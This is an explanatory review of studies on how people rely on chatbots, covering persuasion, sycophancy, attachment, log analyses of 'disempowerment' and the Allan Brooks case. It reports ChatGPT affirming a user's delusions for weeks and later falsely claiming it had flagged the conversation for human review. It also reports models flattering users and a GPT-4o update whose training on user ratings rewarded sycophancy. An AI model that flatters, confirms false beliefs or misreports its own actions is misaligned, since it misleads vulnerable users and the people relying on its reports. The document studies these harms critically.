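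The participants came from two universities, were 22 years old on average, and rated their familiarity with chatbots at 3 out of 5. They passed on false information even though they were not complete beginners. Liu and colleagues think novices are easier to persuade with fluent or technical language. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Misjudging what a model can do

Language models can do hard tasks and still fail at easier ones. Users may reasonably expect otherwise, because a person who can translate a legal contract can also count the letters in a word. Models can summarise huge amounts of text and write in dozens of languages, yet they have failed to count the letters in common words, partly because a model handles text in pieces and doesn't directly receive the separate letters. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities the "jagged frontier". This pattern also changes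 with each new model, so a user who learns where one model fails may be wrong about the next.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to this pattern. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money to use the tool themselves. They would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram, so those who expected it to work would bid more.

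Participants who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. If they expected to do as well as the demonstrations, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten would be worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time would be worth 25 cents. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. The low bids may partly reflect participants' doubts that they could write their own descriptions, or a dislike of gambling even on good odds. Even so, people seem to have undervalued the reliable tool much more than the unreliable one.

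Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But after five failures on easy diagrams, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid about 9 cents less than people who follow the subject more closely. This result came from a follow-up analysis, and reading about AI is not the same as knowing how to use it, but it suggests that mistakes on easy tasks put off people who haven't heard that such mistakes are normal.

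The pattern of failures was also unusually easy to learn here, because everyone watched the attempts in order of difficulty and then got a summary of the results. In everyday use nobody supplies a summary, and a user may never learn that an answer was wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept strange failures if they can predict them. A calculator is nothing like a human mind either, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

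People who undervalue a good tool reject correct advice, which is the opposite of overreliance. Some users in the Oxford trial did something similar when they left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Experiments with simpler algorithms found that people abandoned them after even minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than they would a human adviser, which is known as algorithm aversion. Other experiments found that people favoured algorithms over human judgement.

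The same person can easily trust a chatbot both too little and too much, giving up on it after an obvious error and then believing it about something they can't judge. General advice to trust chatbots less might therefore reduce overreliance only by making people reject more good answers.

### Persuasion

It matters how convincing models can be when people judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A baseline group instead had a neutral chat with GPT-4o about a non-political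 subject.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. To give the debaters the best chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for an average of eight hours of research, and offered bonuses with a top prize of £1,000. The AI persuaders were frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by providing information.

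| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations with a record of how far each had moved the other person, and could see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote more and made more factual claims, but the improvement in persuasion was not statistically significant. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting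 it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

The AI models were more persuasive than the human debaters mostly because they wrote more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at the debaters' speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. They also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims changed more minds. Because the researchers slowed and shortened the messages at the same time, they can't say exactly how much the number of claims contributed.

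False claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. A well-informed person would need a long time to check 37 claims, and the conversations lasted 14 minutes.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude was therefore "more than three times as effective", but the difference was about 15 pence, given from money participants had just received. The canvassers also had to type, and their skill may depend on being heard and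 seen.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who rated their attitudes a second time, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment left no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect on the average person, but chatbot users have many conversations, and these experiments did not test the effect of repeated ones.

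The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so there is little sign that persuasion by AI is a problem only for the uninformed.

These models were told to persuade, and participants had signed up for paid conversations with a stranger. A chatbot answering tax questions has no such instructions by default, and its user can close the window. But a campaign or company could put them in a hidden system prompt, and the user might have no way of knowing.

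### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Reddit's verdicts can be wrong, and newer models may flatter less, but a few questionable verdicts can't explain a gap this large.

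The researchers then tested the effects of such replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters after a disapproving reply and in 50% after an endorsing one.

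People liked the flattery, rating endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Participants thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had written it, but the advice changed their judgement just as much.

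Experience with AI doesn't appear to protect people much. The effects held when Cheng and colleagues accounted for people's familiarity with AI, and in one experiment a positive attitude towards AI made people more susceptible. This fits how flattery works, because someone who knows that models invent references can still enjoy being told that a quarrel was the other person's fault, and can't check that claim by looking up a reference.

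The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so some of the difference may come from disapproving replies making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but participants often took neutral replies as approval.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a default chatbot with an objective version and two versions made to flatter users, all on everyday tasks. Users rated the objective version lower than the default on respect, satisfaction and trust, and rated the default about the same as the flattering versions. They exchanged a similar number of messages with every version, so flattery didn't keep them talking longer, at least in short discussions.

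A chatbot that agrees with users can mislead them even when it says nothing false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers while a chatbot supplied further examples. The rule might be that the numbers must increase, while a user suspects that they must be even. If the chatbot offers only increasing even numbers, every example is correct, but the user grows more certain of the wrong rule and never discovers the mistake. People shown random sequences that fit the true rule found it nearly five times as often as people who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one explicitly told to confirm the user's guess.

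Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects accounts from people who felt that ChatGPT's praise had become worthless because it praised everything, and from a few who lost confidence in their own work when they realised this. Others welcomed the validation and said it had helped their mental health. People who never noticed wouldn't have written about it, so we can't tell from these accounts how common noticing is.

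The best-known case of chatbot flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of the model praising plainly bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its automated tests looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version.

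This is roughly what the experiments would lead us to expect. If people prefer flattering replies, training a chatbot on their ratings will make it flatter them more, and asking users whether they are happy won't reveal the problem. The update was unusual mainly because it was so clumsy that people complained, and a milder version might have gone unnoticed.

### Attachment

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 people, run by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot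 and problematic use.

In the results that got the most attention, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused these outcomes.

Random assignment does allow causal conclusions about voice and subject matter, but those findings were weaker and more mixed. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than those who could choose any subject. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one makes people lonelier than not using one.

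Ibrahim and colleagues randomised how the chatbot treats its user, which probably matters more. Their sample of 1,364 people matched the US population. For three weeks, participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The neutral chatbot offered several perspectives without taking sides, which avoids the main weakness of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

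Most people prefer friends and family to an AI for personal advice. In the group with the flattering chatbot, this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the group with the neutral one, so people were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), but they spent no less time with others.

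These differences are small. A fifth of a point doesn't suggest widespread isolation, and the difference in social satisfaction came from a measure that the researchers had registered as exploratory. But the cause is much clearer than in the results on heavy use, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the flattering chatbot. Three weeks is also short compared with how long people keep using these products.

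The researchers suggest this happened because of how understood people felt. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the flattering group. A shorter experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and they felt less need to talk about it further. That could be harmless if the chatbot's advice was good, but if it was bad, they were also less likely to hear a second opinion.

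Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to all three chatbots without labels and pick the one they would most like to continue with, and 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

The effect doesn't seem to fade with practice, although new users at least start without the habit of asking the chatbot first. Over the three weeks, people in the flattering group felt more and more understood by the chatbot, even though the researchers reset it after every conversation so that it remembered nothing about them. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, though their study didn't assign trust at random.

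## Records of real conversations

The longest attachment trial lasted only four weeks, and its participants knew they were being studied. Records of ordinary use include people who have used a chatbot for years. They also contain diagnoses, family quarrels and occasionally passwords, and few users would want researchers to read them.

### How providers study conversations without reading them

Providers get around this by having a language model do the reading. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, describe how they did so for 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app:

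1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each remaining conversation with written definitions and rated it on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".
3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and the chatbot had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using typical phrases in place of exact quotations.

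The researchers then worked from the counts and group summaries. A summary of three people who share a rare disease could still identify them, so providers drop very small groups or merge them with similar ones. OpenAI likewise publishes only breakdowns of ChatGPT use that meet its privacy thresholds.

Under this procedure, the conversation about the rash might become "user asks about a skin complaint and receives possible causes", in a group with thousands of others. Nobody would see that he never mentioned a fever. A researcher who later wanted to know how often people leave out symptoms would have to write a new definition and run the model over the conversations again, but Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations only for a limited time. An unusual harm may also disappear from the results along with the small group it belongs to.

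The model used to analyze the conversations also makes mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that its ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases. The screening model missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that mattered. The researchers also noticed that some summaries of grouped conversations didn't quite match the conversations themselves.

However carefully researchers label a conversation, they can't learn from it what happened after the user closed the window, and they may not see how it relates to the user's other conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so someone who asked every night for a month whether their partner still loved them would look the same as thirty people with an ordinary worry.

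Logs also contain less information about users as chatbots do more on their own. In a report with data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers that works with less supervision, the median session for the same task had one human message. A researcher can't learn much from one message about what the user thought of the result.

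### What people ask for

In 2025 OpenAI and a Harvard economist published a study of 1.58 million randomly sampled ChatGPT messages. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, users sought practical guidance in 28.3% of the messages, help with writing in 28.1% and information in 21.3%. About 73% of the messages were unrelated to work.

The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "doing" means wanting a finished output such as a draft, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without requesting anything. About 49% of messages were asking, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which calls coding and self-expression "niche activities". United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at roughly 10%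 of messages, or 250 million a day. At that volume, even a niche use that made up 1% of messages would account for 25 million a day.

The shift towards personal use has continued since then. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations in which the share of work messages on consumer accounts fell steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. Earlier data suggested that the shift came more from existing users changing their habits than from new users arriving. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the trend continued in the first quarter of 2026.

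By August 2026, guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing or finding images and other media had grown fastest, reaching 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely to want a finished output at work as outside work, where asking remained the largest category. People over 35 had increased their share of messages in almost every country. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, so it understates business and technical use but gives a better picture of how untrained people use chatbots.

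Claude's users do more technical work, but they are changing in the same direction. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude.ai conversations that were personal rose from 35% to 42%, partly because more casual users had signed up and some students were on holiday. In spring 2026, personal conversations made up about 35% of chats and similar sessions on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people asked more about medical problems, investments and their feelings. Requests for advice on sleep peaked around 5 a.m.

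This drift probably makes wrong answers harder to catch, since few people can check medical advice as easily as a draft email. Claude's replies also took about one more year of education to understand than the users' own messages. Some of that gap may only reflect the difference between a hasty question and a polished reply, but it could still make the replies hard for some people to follow.

### Whether people improve with practice

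Months of daily use might teach people things that a 45-minute lesson can't. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1 million conversations from a week in February 2026, drawn from Claude.ai and from the interface developers use to build Claude into other software. The researchers compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users.

The long-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. Anthropic's summary reports a 10% higher success rate, which is presumably the same gap in relative terms.

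Long-standing users might bring tasks that are easier for Claude. To check this, the researchers compared users whose conversations matched by task in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation involves, and by narrower groups of similar requests, such as valuing particular companies. The gap shrank to about 3 points, so some of the original difference came from the choice of task.

The researchers also held constant which model people used, which country they were in, and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Someone who chose a stronger model could get better answers without being any better at asking. With all these controls, the gap grew by one point, to about 4 points. A gap can grow if long-standing users are more common in situations where conversations tend to fail, but a one-point change is too small to support much interpretation.

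A more serious problem is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It had only the transcript, so it may well have counted a conversation as a success when the user accepted a wrong answer and said thank you. Many participants in the Oxford medical trial would probably have seemed satisfied by this measure. Experienced users may also state their goals more clearly, which would make it easier for Claude to conclude that those goals were met, even when the answer was wrong.

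Even if the ratings are accurate, practice may not be the cause. People who signed up early were more likely to be programmers or other technical workers. The requests with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up, while those with the newest users included haikus, sports scores and party food. Matching by task only partly corrects for this, because a software engineer and a beginner can ask for the same script and know very different amounts about it.

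Disappointed users also leave, which can raise the average success rate of those who remain. Suppose half of new users succeed 70% of the time and the other half 50%, so the average is 60%. If half of the less successful users give up within six months, the average among the remaining users rises to about 63%, although nobody has learned anything. This three-point rise is about as large as the gap Anthropic found within the same task.

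Anthropic acknowledges both explanations and expects to separate them from learning as it collects more data. For now, the result is weak evidence that people get better through use. Even if practice explains the whole 4-point gap, that is a modest improvement for at least six months of use.

In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) tracked how people's requests change over time, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models that users had agreed to share. They kept 211,414 requests from 317,373 opening messages, leaving out simple factual questions, spam and near-duplicates. They then used a language model to divide each request into the task, any context, any role the user gave the chatbot, and the remaining words, such as "could you please". They had trained the model on examples that a person labelled or checked whenever two models disagreed.

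They focused on 2,092 people who had used the service for more than 14 days and started at least ten conversations. Users' first requests mostly contained a task and little else. By the twentieth, users more often added context to the task. Because this compares early and late requests among people who stayed, users leaving the service is less of a problem here than in Anthropic's study.

Zhu and colleagues include any text the user pastes in when they measure context, so users who give more context over time may not have learned to describe their problems better. Someone who begins by asking for a poem and later asks for summaries of long articles would show the same pattern. An increase in relevant detail would be an improvement, since missing details caused much of the trouble in the medical trial.

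Users also settled into habits. As they gained experience, their consecutive requests became more alike, and this trend largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled each person's requests into random order. People may therefore keep a way of asking that seems to work, whether it is good or mediocre. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers improved. Their data are mostly in English and end in May 2024, so the users were getting used to much weaker models than today's.

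### Whether people question the answers

Some checking is visible in the conversation, such as when a user asks for reasons or points out that something is missing. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured how often this happens in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. It uses a list of 24 behaviours that the list's developers associate with safe and effective use of AI. Claude models marked 11 of these as present or absent. The others, such as telling people that AI helped with a piece of work, can't appear in a chat.

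In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave much more guidance in these conversations, but they challenged Claude less:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a document, code or tool |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Giving examples | +13.4 points |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 points |
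| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Asking Claude to explain its reasoning | −3.1 points |

People may check a chatbot's work less carefully when it looks finished, because a neatly formatted report resembles one that somebody has already checked. This would fit the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people who overrelied on a chatbot pasted whole paragraphs unchanged. But Anthropic offers two explanations that don't involve carelessness. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a page layout, and people may check the work outside the chat, by running a program or showing a draft to a colleague. These explanations seem quite strong for code and weaker for documents, but the published comparison combines code and documents.

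About 86% of the conversations included follow-up requests that built on earlier replies. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to continue the conversation. That may be good advice, but a longer conversation also gives people more chances to show any of the listed behaviours, so the rates would be higher even if following up taught them nothing. Liu and colleagues also found people who questioned a chatbot at length but eventually accepted its false answer.

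Only 30% of conversations contained instructions about how Claude should work with the user, such as a request to push back on wrong assumptions. The share is probably lower among untrained users generally, because the sample excluded one-message exchanges and small talk, and Anthropic thinks its users lean towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI.

### When the chatbot's judgement replaces the user's

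Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment.

Take a user who is going through a bad patch with a partner. The chatbot might confirm, after hearing one side, that the partner is manipulative. It might tell the user to put self-protection ahead of talking things through, although the user cares more about the relationship. Or it might write an angry message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets. The researchers give each of these problems its own name, and Anthropic published the rates of severe cases in a summary of the study:

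| Kind of distortion | Meaning | Example of a severe case | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
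| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions or actions that depend on personal values to the chatbot | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential distortion. A conversation counts if it could mislead someone, because researchers can rarely tell from the log what the person came to believe or truly valued. If people have 100 million conversations a day, a round number the researchers assume, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

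The severe rates are sensitive to small rating errors. In 100,000 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 400 as moderate for reality distortion and 76 as severe. If it had rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the severe cases. The 95% figure can't rule this out, because it counts ratings one level apart as agreement. Claude could also have rated some conversations too low, so the order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact rates.

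Personal subjects had much higher rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness and on society and culture. In software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. Claude's overall rates are therefore low partly because its users write so much code. A chatbot whose users mostly want personal advice could have higher rates even if it behaved exactly as Claude does.

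In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude agreed too strongly with something the user already suspected far more often than it made something up, which was rare. The suspicion was usually about what another person thought or felt. In the worst cases, users presented coincidences and technical glitches as signs of surveillance, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users came back with more elaborate theories. In the conversations with potential for action distortion, Claude commonly wrote ready-made scripts. Some users asked for one romantic message after another, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending each one.

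Conversations about values are harder to judge. The researchers treat it as a warning sign when Claude calls somebody's partner "abusive" without helping the user work out their own values. But some partners are abusive, and a person in danger may need to hear that plainly. The researchers say that safety should come first in a crisis, but a classifier with only one side's account of a relationship can't reliably tell good advice from an overconfident judgment. The classifier also made cruder errors, such as flagging users who demanded that Claude call them "Master" when it was meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority.

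A smaller number of conversations contained signs that users' beliefs or actions had actually been distorted. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely minimum, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it.

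Distortion was more common when users were more vulnerable or more emotionally attached to Claude. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and about 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment. The correlation suggests that the people who most need sound advice are less likely to get it, though it doesn't establish that vulnerability or attachment causes distortion.

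### Users' ratings

Claude.ai has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and pressing one sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations rated this way. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but the result agrees with the experiments in which participants preferred flattering replies.

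By contrast, users gave below-average ratings when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted moral judgements that weren't their own. People who had apparently come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average, which makes sense because they wouldn't have known that the belief was false.

Training a chatbot directly on such ratings would therefore reward some of the wrong behaviour, as OpenAI found with its update to GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made the behaviour neither much more nor much less common, so Anthropic's standard training signal did better than raw ratings would suggest but didn't correct the problem.

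In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out shortly before, but the increase was spread over several months. As models became more capable, users may have had fewer simple failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to discuss private matters. Anthropic has observed that sycophancy declined from one generation of models to the next, which fits these two explanations better than the idea that Claude simply got worse.

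Anthropic stresses that users ask for these replies and rarely push back, and it recommends educating them. Users do ask, often explicitly, but Claude wrote "CONFIRMED" to people who believed they were under surveillance. Blaming the user has the same weakness here as in the medical trial. A frightened person may struggle to remember a lesson about keeping their own judgement.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

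The most widely quoted figures on chatbot users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated what share of its users show signs of a crisis in a given week. The last two columns apply the October 2025 rates to ChatGPT's weekly users then and now, and the final one assumes that the rates haven't changed:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
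|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Some people fall into more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI also expects its definitions and methods to change, and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these.

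Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations contains signs of psychosis, and that a classifier finds all of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. In a million conversations, it would flag 100 correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. The same trade-off applies to systems that flag sessions while they are still running. But many people in a crisis never write about it, or write about it too indirectly for the classifier to detect, so the true numbers could be higher or lower than the counts.

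The numbers also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. To tell whether it adds to the problem, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use it, or follow the same people from before they started. The figure for emotional attachment is somewhat different, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But people who became attached may already have been lonely, with little human company for ChatGPT to replace.

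These rates also can't show whether ChatGPT is safer than Claude. OpenAI counted people over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so a person who opens ten chats in a week could be counted up to ten times in Anthropic's figures but at most once in OpenAI's. And "severe vulnerability" covers many troubles besides suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI published its estimates alongside an update to GPT-5, which it said had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65% to 80%. "Unsatisfactory" means that a reply didn't fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines, which it had reviewed with outside clinicians. When clinicians judged whether replies were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Where they disagreed, a classifier trained to copy their judgements would have to match some clinicians and contradict others, and researchers can't tell from a log which reply would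 have helped the person more.

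## Case reports and court records

For a few chatbot users, interviews, hospital notes or court papers record what happened after the conversation ended. Some of these users have also shared their transcripts.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father of three with a small business in Canada, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. He had no history of mental illness. Brooks later let Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyse the full transcript of his chatbot conversations, which is more than a million words long. Adler reports his findings in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

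According to a collection of cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, Brooks began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT. As his mathematical idea grew, he kept asking whether it was real, and once asked whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up. ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. It also told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

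*Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* (Wilkins) reports that Brooks went without food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America to warn them. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the episode lasted about three weeks and the conversation took about 300 hours. That is an average of roughly 14 hours a day.

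Each time Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real, its answer could have changed the course of the conversation. He had a sensible doubt and took it to the chatbot that had made the claim, like the people in the experiment by Liu and colleagues who asked a chatbot whether there was air on the moon. Google's chatbot, Gemini, finally helped him stop believing in the discovery. ChatGPT was replying after weeks of agreeing with him, whereas Gemini was new to the discussion. That may be why Gemini's response was more sober, but Gemini is also a different model, and one case can't separate the two explanations.

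Adler also ran the transcript through a set of safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released for anyone to use. The classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler concludes that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem but hadn't connected them to anything that would act on it.

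Adler chose this transcript because he knew how it ended, so the high percentages aren't enough to judge whether the classifiers would have made a useful alarm. That would also require knowing how often they flag harmless conversations, such as a cheerful one about someone's novel. The percentages do show that ChatGPT agreed with the user through most of the conversation, so journalists didn't create that impression by picking out a few bad replies.

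### The report that ChatGPT never made

After Brooks understood what had happened, he wanted OpenAI to fix the problem for other users. He told ChatGPT that the problem needed to be reported immediately, and it replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. When he questioned this, ChatGPT said that his expressions of distress automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

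ChatGPT had made this up. It had no way to send a conversation to a human reviewer or to check whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email.

Brooks had little chance of discovering this in the chat. If a chatbot has no tool for filing reports, writing "I have escalated this" sends nothing, but users can't normally see the full list of its tools. Because ChatGPT can search the web, a user has no obvious reason to think it can't contact OpenAI. Brooks also wouldn't have seen a genuine report go through OpenAI's systems. When he asked for proof, he got more text from the same model.

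Knowing how language models work wouldn't have settled the matter either, because providers keep adding functions. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew that ChatGPT used to lack this ability. He told Nolan that the replies were so emphatic that he wondered whether OpenAI had since added it, so he wrote to the company, which answered him.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI, describing severe psychological effects and offering the transcripts. After an automated exchange, the support team told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He objected that he was reporting psychological harm, and OpenAI replied that models can make things up and suggested the thumbs-down button. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, but again got no reply that dealt with the details.

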